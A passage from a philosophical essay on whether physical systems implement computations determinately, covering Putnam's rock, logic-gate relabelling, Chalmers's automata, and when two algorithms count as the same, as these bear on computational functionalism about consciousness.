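*a* = *s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇  and  *b* = *s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆

Let *f* send *a* to A and *b* to B. The rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, so under this map it runs the sequence ABABABA. The method works for any other automaton without inputs, because the bottom row of the table can list any sequence of states the automaton goes through.

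The proof needs four premises:

1. The rock is never in the same maximal state at two different times. Otherwise a single physical state could belong to both *a* and *b*. Putnam's reason is that radiation and gravity from natural clocks constantly affect the rock.
2. Physical change is continuous. Putnam uses this to argue that being in *a* causes the rock to go into *b*.
3. Any set of maximal states counts as a physical state, however little its members have in common.
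4. The transitions need to hold only on the run that actually takes place, under the conditions that actually obtain.

If the proof works, and if running the right automaton is enough for consciousness, then the rock is conscious. In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) use this consequence as a reductio of computational functionalism. Bishop calls the reductio "Dancing with Pixies". They say that clouds, rivers and the economy would also be conscious.

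### One gate with two logical functions

Putnam's map is bizarre, but even sensible maps can disagree. Bishop and Nasuto give an example from Spencer and colleagues (2013). An electronic gate has two inputs and one output, and its output is 5 volts only when both inputs are 5 volts. The last two columns below translate the same voltages into truth values, with T for true and F for false.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V means true | If 0 V means true |
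|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | F, F → F | T, T → T |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | F, T → F | T, F → T |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | T, F → F | F, T → T |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | T, T → T | F, F → F |

The gate computes AND under the first labelling, because the output is true only if both inputs are, and OR under the second, because the output is true if at least one input is. Both labellings are simple, and engineers call them positive and negative logic. Both remain correct for any input voltages.

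The rock and the gate raise different problems, which fit well with the distinction that *Implementation, individuation, and triviality in computational theories* draws between trivialising implementation and trivialising individuation. The rock example casts doubt on whether anything fails to compute. In the gate example, we can agree that the gate computes something and still be unable to say which function it computes.

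Making a circuit larger does not usually remove the ambiguity. Bishop and Nasuto accept that the number of consistent readings falls as a circuit becomes more complex, but exchanging the labels 0 and 1 everywhere still changes the function most circuits compute. An inverter is an exception, because it turns each value into the other under either labelling. A circuit that adds four-bit numbers and discards any carry beyond the fourth bit is more typical. Given 3 and 4, it returns 7. If we exchange the labels, the same voltages stand for the inputs 12 and 11 and the output 8. The circuit now computes *x* + *y* + 1, since 12 + 11 + 1 is 24, and discarding the carry leaves 8.

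### Requiring reliable transitions

Chalmers objects to Putnam's premise that the transitions need to hold only on the actual run. If a system implements a transition from A to B, it would go into a B-state from any A-state, however it came to be in that state. Chalmers does not object to Putnam's odd groupings of physical states, because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could rule them out, and the distinction would have to be objective if having a mind is an objective matter.

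Putnam's rock fails this test in two ways. First, a slightly warmer breeze at 12:03 might have put it into a maximal state that belongs to neither *a* nor *b*. Putnam replied that an omniscient observer could predict the rock's next state from its present state and surroundings, but he also let the observer know the surroundings during the next minute, which Chalmers considers illegitimate. Second, Putnam matched the rock to only one trace of the automaton, the list of states it goes through on one run, so the rock lacks states for the parts that run never reaches. If the table includes a transition from C to D, some states of the rock must correspond to C, and if the rock were in one of them, it would have to go into a D-state.

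The revised definition therefore requires a map onto all the automaton's states and reliable transitions for every entry in its table. But Chalmers himself proves that this excludes very little. Suppose a system contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays in any position it is put in. For an automaton in which A and B alternate, and C and D alternate, we can use this map:

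| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

The system runs ABAB with the dial at 1, but would have run CDCD if someone had turned the dial to 2. We can match any remaining formal states to physical states by adding more dial positions, so every system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs. Chalmers thinks most physical systems contain both. The marks on a rock can serve as a dial, and he suggests that radioactive decay patterns might provide a clock.

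Even after we add inputs and outputs, a system that stores a complete record of its inputs would implement every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. Suppose a departure board looks up its answers in a table and stores such a record. For any automaton that behaves the same way, each record determines what state the automaton would be in by now, so we can map the record to that state. The mapping then preserves every transition among the states that the automaton can reach, including those for inputs that nobody gives. The lookup table would therefore implement the sorting procedure, although a functionalist at the algorithmic level wants to tell the two apart. Putnam reached a similar conclusion in 1988. He wrote, in a passage that Bishop and Nasuto quote, that functionalism, if correct, "would imply behaviourism".

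### Requiring separate parts

The map for the clock and dial is possible because a state of an ordinary automaton has no internal structure. Chalmers therefore replaced ordinary automata with combinatorial-state automata, which he had introduced in 1994. *Causal Topology (2019)* explains that the inputs, outputs and states of such an automaton can have several components. To implement one, a system must have a separate physical part for each component, and each part must respond to the others as the rules prescribe.

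Consider an automaton with two components, *x* and *y*, each either 0 or 1. At each step, *x* takes the old value of *y*, and *y* takes the opposite of the old value of *x*. The pair (*x*, *y*) then runs through a cycle:

(0, 0) → (0, 1) → (1, 1) → (1, 0) → (0, 0)

A clock hand goes through the same cycle if *x* records whether it points left or right and *y* records whether it points up or down. If right and up are 0 and the hand starts between twelve and three, it passes through (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0). But the clock has only one hand, so nothing in it corresponds to *x* separately from *y*. Two connected switches with the same cycle could pass the test. To check, someone could flip the first switch, leave the second alone, and see whether both then do what the rules require.

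The requirement quickly becomes strict as the number of components grows. A system with ten on-off components has 1,024 total states, and each must lead to the right value for all ten components. A rock with a convenient mark on it will not meet that requirement by accident. The strictness comes from the condition for implementation, since finite combinatorial-state automata can't compute anything that ordinary ones can't. *Causal Topology* quotes Chalmers as saying that each has a corresponding ordinary automaton with the same inputs and outputs.

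But swapping the voltage labels still turns AND into OR, and one can still divide a system into parts in different ways. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argues that theories of implementation can avoid Putnam's result and still be consistent with the weaker result that the laws of nature allow a system to implement several different complex automata at once. This is awkward if having the right computational structure is enough for a mind, because each automaton might then give rise to its own mind.

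Requiring a separate physical part for each variable may also exclude too much. An ordinary computer moves data between memory locations while it runs a program, so a variable need not stay in one part. If we allow the part to change, we need a rule for tracking the variable, and an unrestricted rule would again let us match physical states to abstract states as freely as Putnam did. Tim Maudlin separately objects to the idea that possibilities that never occur could affect consciousness.

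Piccinini disputes Chalmers's claim that abstract causal organisation, the pattern of interaction among parts regardless of what they are made of, suffices for mental properties but not for most others, such as digestion. According to Piccinini, a description detailed enough to determine all the causes of behaviour would also capture digestion. If the description leaves out enough to exclude digestion, there is no reason to assume that it captures everything mental. The objection does not affect the definition of implementation, but it shows that a good definition would not establish functionalism.

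### Starting from the mechanism

Piccinini's own theory restricts the possible maps by starting from mechanisms. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) describes a computing system, on this theory, as a mechanism whose organisation lets it manipulate "medium-independent vehicles" according to rules. The vehicles are physical states such as voltages, and the rules depend on the differences between them but not on the material. A rock computes nothing on this theory because it lacks such organisation.

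The account also explains why some groupings of physical states are better than others. If our gate responds in the same way to 4.8 and 5 volts, the two voltages belong together. Nothing about the gate would justify grouping its states by the arrangement of dust on its casing. Ma and Kanai point out that the names "0" and "1" remain arbitrary on this account even though the grouping is not. The theory therefore excludes the rock, but it does not establish that the gate computes AND rather than OR.

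An account that relies on a mechanism's function may also have to explain how the mechanism acquires it. An engineer can give a circuit a function, but nobody designed the brain, so Marcin Miłkowski appeals to natural selection. Bishop and Nasuto reply that selection favours mechanisms for their contribution to survival and doesn't attach a computational description to them. For example, a gate could benefit an animal by making it flee only when two sensors are active. The benefit would be the same whether a biologist described the gate as AND or as OR. If functions depend on evolutionary history, two physically identical brains with different histories could compute different things, so a map from present physical states alone could not determine what either brain computes.

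Neal Anderson and Piccinini propose a stricter test in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024), which defends a robust mapping account. Roughly, the physical states must carry neither more nor less information about the course of the computation than the computational states do. Well-made computers can meet this standard because a circuit's present digital state includes everything about the circuit that affects its next one. Putnam's rock fails because its state at 12:02 belongs to *s*₃, which carries information about how far the run has got that the computational state A does not. The account keeps the idea of a map but excludes maps that depend on extra physical information. It still allows both readings of the gate, since exchanging two labels does not change any quantity of information. It is also unclear how a noisy brain could meet such an exact standard.

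### Limiting the work that the map does

Putnam's construction works only if someone has already calculated the sequence of states. Suppose we want a rock to sort the trains in the order 3, 1, 4, 2. We can assign one minute of the rock's history to that list, the next to 1, 3, 4, 2, and so on until we reach the sorted list. But to write down this map we have to sort the trains ourselves, and we would have to do it again for a different starting order.

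The computer scientist Scott Aaronson turns this into a test in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). If translating between a system's states and the computation's states is as hard as solving the problem from scratch, then the translation, not the system, does the computing. To check, we can remove the rock and see whether the task becomes any harder. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* uses the same approach to argue that the rock examples fail on grounds of computational complexity, the study of how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size.

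This removes the exotic maps without having to decide which physical states are natural. But both readings of the gate still pass, because exchanging two labels takes almost no work. The test also needs a limit on how much work the map may do. Complexity theory mainly compares methods over inputs of unlimited size, but a brain receives a finite number of inputs in its life, and a large enough table could in principle contain the answer to every one. Some genuine computations might also fail the test. For example, a computer can add two encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but decrypting the result takes much more work than the addition.

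### Including a user

Representational accounts start from what a computation is about or what someone uses it for. Ma and Kanai describe an influential version by Horsman and colleagues (2014), in which computation is the use of a physical system to model something abstract. A user encodes a problem in the system's physical state, lets the system change, and decodes the result. On this account, the rock does not compute because nobody uses it this way. The gate has a definite function once someone uses it, because an engineer who treats 5 volts as true is using an AND gate.

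This answer is reasonable for a theory of computers, but functionalists want computation to explain minds. If a brain computes only when someone encodes and decodes its states, either it needs an outside user or the brain's owner must already be able to represent things. Ma and Kanai leave open whether all computation requires encoding and decoding. They distinguish dependence on an interpreter from dependence on causal relations to the environment, which could exist without an interpreter.

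*Computation in Context (2024)* defends a less demanding kind of relativity. It argues that systems implement computations relative to labelling schemes, which are specific ways of regarding those systems computationally, and that there can be non-arbitrary grounds for using one scheme over another. But good grounds for one scheme need not exclude all others. An engineer has grounds for choosing positive logic, and another engineer may have equally good grounds for choosing negative logic.

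One could also leave physical realisation undefined. *Computational Implementation (2016)* treats it as a primitive concept and tries to clarify it without giving non-circular conditions for it. This is defensible, since few important philosophical concepts have such conditions. But a definition of functionalism that relied on this primitive concept would leave disagreements about what a system realises to individual judgement.

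These arguments refute the simple mapping account, on which Putnam's universal conclusion depends. Under each repair, the rock no longer computes everything, unless it has unusual parts or users that meet the repair's conditions. One system can still compute several things, and the repairs that choose among them do so by adding facts about purpose, history or use. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) addresses this difficulty by citing Mark Sprevak's 2018 analysis of triviality arguments for the point that even which computation a mechanism performs depends on an external specification of the relevant states.

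### Symbols and mapmakers

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, draws the much stronger conclusion that computation exists only as a conscious agent's description of physical events and so cannot produce consciousness. He calls the opposite view the abstraction fallacy.

Lerchner separates discretisation from alphabetisation. Discretisation is a physical process, such as a transistor settling at 5 volts. Alphabetisation assigns such stable states to a finite set of symbols, such as 0 and 1. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a physical change, but the computational description may count both values as the same symbol. According to Lerchner, only a "mapmaker", a living agent with experiences, can establish that identity. He also holds that the abstract states to which physical states are mapped are concepts, which the mapmaker forms from experience, so experience must come before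 computation.

But the ordinary theory of implementation does not include this last premise. The Coke machine's table defined S1 by what coins do to it, without requiring anyone to have a concept of S1. An agent needs concepts to write the table, just as someone needs concepts to describe a planet's orbit, but it does not follow that the pattern in the table or the orbit depends on that agent. To reach his conclusion, Lerchner has to show that the grouping of physical states, and not only the naming of the groups, depends on a mapmaker.

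Lerchner gives the example of a device that steps through a fixed sequence of stable voltages. Depending on the key used to interpret the voltages, the sequence is a melody, the same melody backwards, a series of stock-market prices, or noise divided into different units. He concludes that nothing in the voltages makes one of these readings correct.

These readings involve three different kinds of choice. Beethoven's Fifth begins with three Gs and an E flat, which the device might encode as 3, 3, 3 and 2 volts. To read this backwards, we would have to interpret the first 3 volts as E flat and the next as G, which no fixed key from voltages to notes can do. The key would have to change with time or use other physical details to tell the three equal voltages apart, as Putnam did with the rock. Reading the voltages as prices only changes their names, since the price stays the same for three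 steps and then changes. Reading them as noise with different units changes which physical states are grouped together. A defender of computation can accept the renaming without accepting the other two choices.

### Labels, partitions and grain

Ma and Kanai reply similarly, although they treat the backward melody as just another label. They divide the identification of a computation into three tiers.

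| Tier | What one chooses | Example | What settles the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Names for states | Calling 5 volts "true" | Convention |
| Partition | A boundary, a set of state variables and the permitted interventions | Describing a group of neurons by firing rates or by membrane potentials | Theory, subject to experiment |
| Grain | A level of resolution within the partition | The level at which transitions are most informative | The system's dynamics, once the partition and the criterion are fixed |

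They say Lerchner's argument succeeds against any theory that makes consciousness depend on labels. But changing a partition is different from changing a label. No experiment can show that it was wrong to call 5 volts "true", whereas an experiment can show that a partition is wrong if someone intervenes and an effect predicted from the partition doesn't appear.

In their version of functionalism, a computational property must meet two criteria to be a candidate for making a system conscious. C1 requires that the property stay the same under relabellings that preserve the system's structure. Swapping the names of the *x*- and *y*-axes, for instance, does not change a triangle's angles. C2 requires that the system's variables constrain one another, and that this organisation show up in how the system responds to interventions. Meeting both criteria is not sufficient for consciousness.

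Their main examples illustrate C2. A Hopfield network, whose connected units settle into stored patterns, meets it. The network returns to the same pattern after a small disturbance, but a larger one can send it to a different pattern. A lookup table with the same inputs and outputs has no such organisation, and a recording of the network's activity doesn't respond to disturbances as the network does. A bimetallic strip that bends with temperature responds reliably to intervention but fails C2 because it has only one variable at this level of description.

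Bishop and Nasuto side with Lerchner. Responding to Kanai's view that consciousness depends on intrinsic causal organisation, they agree that voltages constrain one another whether or not anyone is watching. But they argue that "the right organisation" is a type that many physical systems can share, and that all types are abstract, so someone still has to decide which systems belong to it. They add that two systems could have the same causal organisation while only one maintains itself through metabolism and so has something at stake in what happens to it.

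The argument about types would rule out far too much. Storms are also a type with many members, and they exist whether or not meteorologists group them. Bishop and Nasuto themselves attribute consciousness to a type, that of self-maintaining, metabolically closed systems. They defend this by calling metabolic closure an empirically tractable physical property, but Ma and Kanai could say the same of causal organisation. The point about metabolism concerns which organisation matters for consciousness, and would remain even if functionalists had a perfect definition of computation. The choice of states is a more serious problem, because Ma and Kanai concede that they have no principle within the system for selecting the partition.

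### Applying the relabelling test to the gate

The property "computes AND" fails C1, since exchanging the labels turns it into "computes OR". But under either labelling, there is one value that the output has exactly when both inputs have it. This value is "true" on the AND reading and "false" on the OR reading. A functionalist can say that this property is the gate's real organisation and that "AND" and "OR" are two names for it.

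The change still leaves ten distinguishable kinds of gate. Of the 16 possible functions from two truth values to one, four stay the same if we exchange true and false throughout, and the other 12 form six pairs, such as AND and OR. The four-bit circuit likewise has one organisation, which we can describe as *x* + *y* or as *x* + *y* + 1.

But the answer depends on which relabellings we allow. If each wire can have its own labels, we can keep 5 volts as "true" at the inputs and make it "false" at the output. The gate then computes NAND, the negation of AND, and only five kinds of gate remain. If we connect the output back to both inputs, our gate will hold either voltage, whereas a gate that outputs 0 volts only when both inputs are at 5 will keep switching between the two. No relabelling removes that difference, because the same wire now carries both input and output and can have only one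 set of labels. Whether AND and NAND are the same function therefore depends on whether a gate's organisation includes its interface, meaning how it behaves when connected to other gates.

Relabelling also cannot help when the groupings differ. Philosophers of computation often use gates with three voltage levels to show this. Suppose a gate produces the following outputs:

| | Input 2 at 0 V | Input 2 at 2.5 V | Input 2 at 5 V |
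|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 at 0 V | 2.5 V | 0 V | 0 V |
| Input 1 at 2.5 V | 0 V | 2.5 V | 2.5 V |
| Input 1 at 5 V | 0 V | 2.5 V | 5 V |

If only 5 volts counts as true, the gate computes AND. If both 2.5 and 5 volts count as true, it computes whether its inputs have the same truth value. Renaming the values cannot turn one function into the other, because AND gives the same output for three of its four input combinations, while the sameness function gives each output for two. Both groupings also give correct predictions under every intervention on the inputs.

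Ma and Kanai allow one partition to be rejected in favour of another if the first systematically obscures stable relations that the second captures. By that standard, the description with all three voltages is better than either reading with two. But the same reasoning would favour still finer descriptions wherever the physics contains more stable relations, so a functionalist needs a reason to stop before describing the system particle by particle.

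Effective information, one measure they mention, could supply a reason. It measures how much intervening on a system's state reveals about what happens next. If we choose each described input level with equal probability, this gate scores about 1.39 bits with three levels, 1 bit on the sameness reading and 0.81 bits on the AND reading. The measure therefore selects the three-level description from these candidates. However, Ma and Kanai acknowledge that different measures can select different grains for the same system, and that the choice between them depends on what one takes consciousness to be.

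## When two algorithms count as the same

Suppose we know how to map the physical states of a brain and a computer to abstract states. We still need a test for whether the two abstract descriptions are the same. The possible tests range from coarse to fine. We can compare them on four programs for the departure board:

- **Smallest-first** is the selection sort described earlier.
- **Largest-last** works from the other end. In each pass, it finds the largest unsorted number and swaps it into the last unsorted place.
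- **Recursive** puts the smallest number first and then calls itself to sort the rest of the list.
- **Compiled** is Smallest-first after a compiler has translated it into a processor's instructions.

Given [3, 1, 4, 2], Smallest-first produces [1, 3, 4, 2], then [1, 2, 4, 3], then [1, 2, 3, 4]. Largest-last produces [3, 1, 2, 4], then [2, 1, 3, 4], then [1, 2, 3, 4].

### From the same outputs to the same text

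The coarsest test is extensional equivalence, which requires two programs to give the same output for every input. All four programs pass, as would insertion sort or a lookup table. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that his machines are equivalent in this sense to Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, a notation for defining functions. Campero and colleagues stress that this equivalence doesn't make a method in one formalism identical to its translation in the other.

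Bisimulation is a finer test, which requires each machine to be able to match the other's every step. A bisimulation pairs states of one machine with states of the other, and it must pair the two starting states. Whenever it pairs *p* with *q*, every step from *p* to a state *p*′ must have a matching step from *q* to some state *q*′, meaning that the two steps look the same to an observer and *p*′ is paired with *q*′. Every step from *q* must likewise have a matching step from *p*.

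For example, one drinks machine might take a coin and let the customer choose Coke or lemonade, while another takes a coin and randomly unlocks only one of the two. Both can produce the sequences "coin, Coke" and "coin, lemonade". But they are not bisimilar, because once the second machine has unlocked the Coke, it can't dispense lemonade, whereas the first machine still can after taking a coin.

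Our sorting programs never make a random choice, so bisimulation requires only that they show the same things in the same order when given the same list. Smallest-first and Largest-last differ after one pass if the list is visible after every pass, but they match if only the finished list is visible, since both take three passes. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (Yanofsky, 2010) puts bisimilarity at the coarse extreme, together with computing the same function, which makes sense if only inputs and outputs are visible.

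After sorting the list, Recursive has to return from its unfinished calls, and Smallest-first has no matching steps. A more lenient version, weak bisimulation, ignores steps that change nothing visible, so it equates the two programs. It also equates Smallest-first with Compiled if we look at the list only between passes. If we look after every instruction, we see a difference, because a processor typically swaps two numbers by storing one and then the other. Partway through the first swap, the memory cells hold 1, 1, 4, 2, a list that Smallest-first never produces.

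An isomorphism of state tables pairs the states one to one and preserves every transition. In 1975, Putnam called this kind of correspondence between two systems "functional isomorphism". In a passage that Murphy (2025) quotes, Putnam compares an electrical computer with one made of cogs and wheels, and says it "doesn't matter at all" that their states have different physical realisations. Isomorphism is stricter than bisimulation if inputs and outputs keep their labels. The Coke machine with a duplicate of S1 is bisimilar to the original, but its three states can't be paired one to one with the original's two. Recursive and Compiled aren't isomorphic to Smallest-first either, because they have more states.

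If we may also relabel the inputs and outputs, as a computational functionalist may want to, the state tables of Smallest-first and Largest-last are isomorphic. The relabeling replaces each number *n* in a list with 5 − *n* and then reverses the list. It leaves 3, 1, 4, 2 unchanged, turns 1, 3, 4, 2 into 3, 1, 2, 4, and turns 1, 2, 4, 3 into 2, 1, 3, 4. These are the lists that Largest-last produces, and the same rule works for every starting list. With the original labels, the tables are not isomorphic, because Smallest-first reaches the same state after one pass from 3, 1, 4, 2 as from 1, 3, 4, 2, but Largest-last does not.

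The strictest test counts two programs as the same algorithm only if their text is identical. It separates all four programs, and it also separates two copies of one program if someone adds a comment to one of them.

| Does the test equate Smallest-first with … | Largest-last? | Recursive? | Compiled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extensional equivalence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak bisimulation, list visible between passes | No | Yes | Yes |
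| Isomorphism, inputs and outputs keep their labels | No | No | No |
| Isomorphism, relabelling allowed | Yes | No | No |
| Identity of text | No | No | No |

Weak bisimulation groups Smallest-first with Recursive and Compiled, whereas isomorphism with relabelling groups Smallest-first with Largest-last, so the tests can't all be ranked from coarse to fine.

### Assembly code and Python

QRI argues that "algorithmic description" is imprecise even for an ordinary computer, because it can refer to programs in different languages, such as assembly code and Python. Assembly code lists a processor's instructions almost one by one, whereas a single Python statement, such as one that swaps two numbers, can require several instructions. Suppose two laptops with different kinds of processor run the same Python program. Their state tables match if each step is a Python statement, but not if each step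 is a processor instruction, so whether the laptops are functionally equivalent depends on which language we use to describe them.

Conversely, an optimising compiler can turn Smallest-first and Recursive into the same machine code, because it can replace a recursive call at the end of a program with a loop. Two identical computers running that code would not differ physically, so no abstraction map could distinguish them, even though their programmers wrote different programs. A functionalist who thinks consciousness depends on the present state of a system therefore can't use the source text as the abstract description. She can use the pattern of steps, but she still has to decide what one step is.

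### The search for a single relation

The finest and coarsest tests for "the same algorithm" are both implausible. The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise equivalence relation, coarser than the first and finer than the second, that captures the intuitive notion. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no such relation exists. They consider only deterministic programs that do a limited amount of work per step and don't interact with anything while running. This restriction strengthens their argument, because a relation that worked for all programs would also have to work for these.

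Competent people disagree about whether some algorithms are the same. Euclid found the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger, whereas modern textbooks usually divide and keep the remainder. For 17 and 6, Euclid's version reaches the answer, 1, after seven subtractions. The modern version takes three divisions, with remainders 5, 1 and 0. A third version uses the distance to the nearest multiple of the smaller number. Since 17 is 1 away from 18, it gets 1 and then 0. Mathematicians call all three the Euclidean algorithm, but a child who can't divide could carry out only the first.

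Translating all algorithms into one low-level language would not settle such disagreements fairly, because the choice of language can determine which algorithms count as the same. Blass and colleagues point out that if a Turing machine represents numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction. The first two versions of Euclid's algorithm then become the same program, just as Smallest-first and Recursive may after compilation.

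Even one person may give different answers about whether two programs are the same algorithm, depending on the purpose. Suppose one program's output is another program's input. We can store the first program's output, or rerun the first program whenever the second needs another character. If both programs are fast and need little memory, storing the output keeps the combination fast but may use a lot of memory, while recomputing it saves memory but takes longer. An engineer with strict limits on time and memory would call these different algorithms, but might consider the difference a detail when working with a large, fast computer.

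An engineer can use one standard for when two algorithms count as the same on a phone and another on a supercomputer, but a realist about consciousness cannot vary the standard in this way.

### Chains of small changes

A deeper problem is that, even for one person with one purpose, judgements that two programs run the same algorithm may not be transitive. That person might judge *P* equivalent to *Q*, and *Q* to *R*, but not *P* to *R*. An equivalence relation has to be transitive, and functionalism needs transitivity because having the same experience is transitive.

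One example comes from Blass's method of sorting exam papers, which I simplify here to a family of programs for 1,000 papers. Program *s* divides the papers into stacks of at most *s*, sorts each stack by insertion sort, and merges the stacks. With *s* = 1, each stack holds a single paper, so the program only has to merge them, and it is mergesort. With *s* = 1,000, there is only one stack, and the program is insertion sort. Raising *s* by one, for example from 7 to 8, never seems enough to create a new algorithm. But if each program is equivalent to the next, then by transitivity mergesort is equivalent to insertion sort.

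Another chain matters more for functionalism, because it ends in a lookup table. Suppose a program asks six yes-or-no questions, and each answer determines the next question. The full tree contains 63 questions, and each run uses six of them. A different program could ask all 63 at once and look up the result in a table with 2⁶³ rows, about nine quintillion. Blass and colleagues connect the two with intermediate programs. Program *k* asks the first *k* questions at once, uses a table with 2ᵏ rows to find its place in the tree, and then continues one question at a time. Each program therefore asks one more question at the start than the program before it.

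A functionalist who thinks the right decision procedure could be conscious but a lookup table could not must explain what happens to experience along such a chain. Experience could disappear at one particular value of *k*, which looks arbitrary, or fade gradually. If it fades, neighbouring programs are not exactly equivalent, and a definition based only on "the same algorithm" does not capture the difference.

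These chains work for inputs of a fixed size. If the number of papers is unlimited, raising the stack limit one paper at a time never turns mergesort into insertion sort, because for any limit, some piles are far larger. But a brain or a departure board handles only limited inputs, so the fixed-size case is the relevant one.

The argument resembles the old puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap. It shows that our intuitive notion of "the same algorithm" has no sharp boundary, but it doesn't show that every sharp boundary is wrong. A scientific theory of consciousness could in principle include one that our intuitions about algorithms miss. Justifying that boundary would require evidence about consciousness, since computer science does not supply it.

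### Attempts at a definition

Yuri Gurevich, one of the three authors of this negative argument, had earlier proposed a precise definition of sequential algorithms. *ASMs and Operational Algorithmic Completeness of Lambda Calculus* (2010) lists his three postulates:

1. An algorithm moves from state to state in separate steps, and each state determines the next.
2. Its states are abstract structures with a fixed vocabulary, so replacing the objects in a state by others in the same arrangement makes no difference.
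3. Each step depends on only a fixed, finite set of terms.

Gurevich proved that every sequential algorithm can be matched by an abstract state machine, a kind of program that can use operations at any level of detail. *The Generic Model of Computation* (2012) explains that the two match step by step and state for state. This result establishes what a sequential algorithm is, but not when two programs express the same one.

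The theory has a precise test, behavioural equivalence, which requires two algorithms to have the same states, the same initial states and the same transitions. Blass and colleagues consider this test too fine, since it separates programs that differ only in the names of their variables. The test also ignores how a program does the work within a step. If the tree program and the table program each finish in one step, they are behaviourally equivalent. The test can distinguish them only if the state records which queries each program makes, so someone must first decide that those queries matter.

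Yiannis Moschovakis disputed Gurevich's approach. He treats recursive definitions as basic and machines as implementations of them, so Recursive would be closer to the algorithm itself than Smallest-first. According to *A Behavioural Theory of Recursive Algorithms* (2020), Gurevich had a convincing theory of sequential algorithms at the time of the debate, but nobody had a comparable one for recursive algorithms. Moschovakis also argued that the meaning of a term is the algorithm for finding what it refers to. Blass and colleagues note that, on that view, asking whether two terms express the same idea is a case of asking whether two algorithms are the same.

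Yanofsky defines an algorithm as a set of equivalent programs, much as Gottlob Frege defined the number 42 as the collection of all sets with 42 members. His rules treat two programs as equivalent if, for example, they differ only in the order of two unrelated processes, or in whether the last round of a loop is written out separately. For a limited programming language, these rules produce a mathematically tidy structure. But while Frege could say exactly when two sets have the same size, Yanofsky calls the sameness of two programs "really a subjective decision" and expects others to choose different rules.

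Another response, in *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014), is to replace the hypothesis that there is one correct relation with the weaker hypothesis that a family of relations captures the intuitive notion to some degree. The paper names the stronger hypothesis after the computer scientist Robin Milner.

*A metric on programs computing the same function* (Doubrovinski, 2025) defines a distance between programs. A chain of rewriting rules turns one program into another, and each rule must preserve what every program computes, not just the one being changed. A rule's complexity is roughly the length of its shortest description. The distance is the lowest complexity that the most complex rule in a chain can have, across all possible chains.

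One might cheat by adding the new program as an inactive comment, one character at a time, and then flipping a switch to activate it. Doubrovinski replies that a general rule for flipping the switch is safe only if the old and new programs compute the same function, and no algorithm can check this for all programs. The rule would therefore have to contain information about when flipping is safe. He proves that, for any function and any limit we set, some programs that compute the function are farther apart than that limit.

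However, the distance does not solve the problem of chains, because it counts only the most complex rule. A thousand small steps give a distance no greater than that of the largest step. For example, one short rule that raises the stack limit by one, applied repeatedly, connects mergesort to insertion sort. Any two short programs are also close, since the rule "replace this text by that one" is short. If we treat programs within a chosen distance as the same, we get a different equivalence relation for each distance, apart from small technical corrections, and Doubrovinski's measure gives no basis for choosing among them.

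### A fixed stock of basic operations

Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, wanted a notion of sameness that psychologists could test. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*, he distinguishes weak equivalence, which is sameness of input and output, from strong equivalence, which requires the same algorithm. To compare algorithms, we first need to know the functional architecture, the basic operations that the system performs directly, because, as he puts it, "there is no neutral way to describe a cognitive process".

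This gives a clear answer to the problem of assembly code and Python. A processor executes its own instructions directly, while a Python program runs on an architecture that other software creates on top of the processor. The computer has both architectures, and each has its own algorithms. Pylyshyn thinks psychologists studying the mind can look for the architecture whose basic operations need no further explanation in terms of thinking.

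One of Pylyshyn's tests measures how the use of time or memory varies with the input. Selection sort makes the same number of comparisons for any list of four numbers, whereas insertion sort makes only three if the list is already sorted and six if it is reversed. If each comparison takes a fixed time, an observer can tell the algorithms apart without knowing how fast the processor is. Pylyshyn calls two programs complexity-equivalent if their use of resources varies with the input in the same way. Under this definition, we can replace a fixed sequence of operations with one operation, but not a loop whose length depends on the input.

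He considers complexity equivalence necessary but not sufficient for strong equivalence. For instance, Smallest-first and Largest-last make the same number of comparisons and swaps on any given list, so counting these can't tell them apart. In other cases the test is stricter than ordinary usage, because it can separate two searches that many theorists would call the same algorithm but that go through a list in different orders.

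To find the basic operations, psychologists can look for signs of intermediate steps. If someone thinking aloud reports a partial result during an operation, the operation is probably not basic. Patterns in children's subtraction mistakes have led researchers to propose many small rules within what looks like one simple skill. Pylyshyn's other main test is cognitive impenetrability, which requires that a basic operation not change in a rule-governed way with a person's goals and beliefs.

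These tests can show that an operation is not basic, but they can't show that the analysis has reached the basic operations. Pylyshyn says that there are no necessary and sufficient conditions for being basic, that what counts as basic depends on one's theory, and that his two main tests may not pick out the same level. This is acceptable in a developing science, but it means that strong equivalence is only as definite as the architecture. The test of impenetrability also requires evidence about goals and beliefs, which is awkward for a functionalist who hopes to use the algorithm to say what they are.

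### Undecidable or undefined

Whether two programs compute the same function is a well-defined question, but no general method can answer it. For any program *H*, we can write a program *P* that, given a number *n*, runs *H* for *n* steps and outputs 1 if *H* has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. *H* never stops exactly when *P* computes the same function as a program that always outputs 0. With a general test for sameness of function, we could therefore decide whether any given program stops, and Turing proved that no program can do that.

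This result does little harm to functionalism. A definition can be correct even if we can't always find out whether it applies. And the difficulty doesn't arise for systems with finitely many states and inputs. We can run the four-train board on all 24 lists, and we can check efficiently whether two finite state tables are bisimilar. The table for a brain would be far too large to check, but this is a practical obstacle.

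The lack of a defined relation is more serious, at least for a realist. The claim that systems running the same algorithm must have the same consciousness has no definite content for a given pair of systems if nothing settles whether they run the same algorithm.

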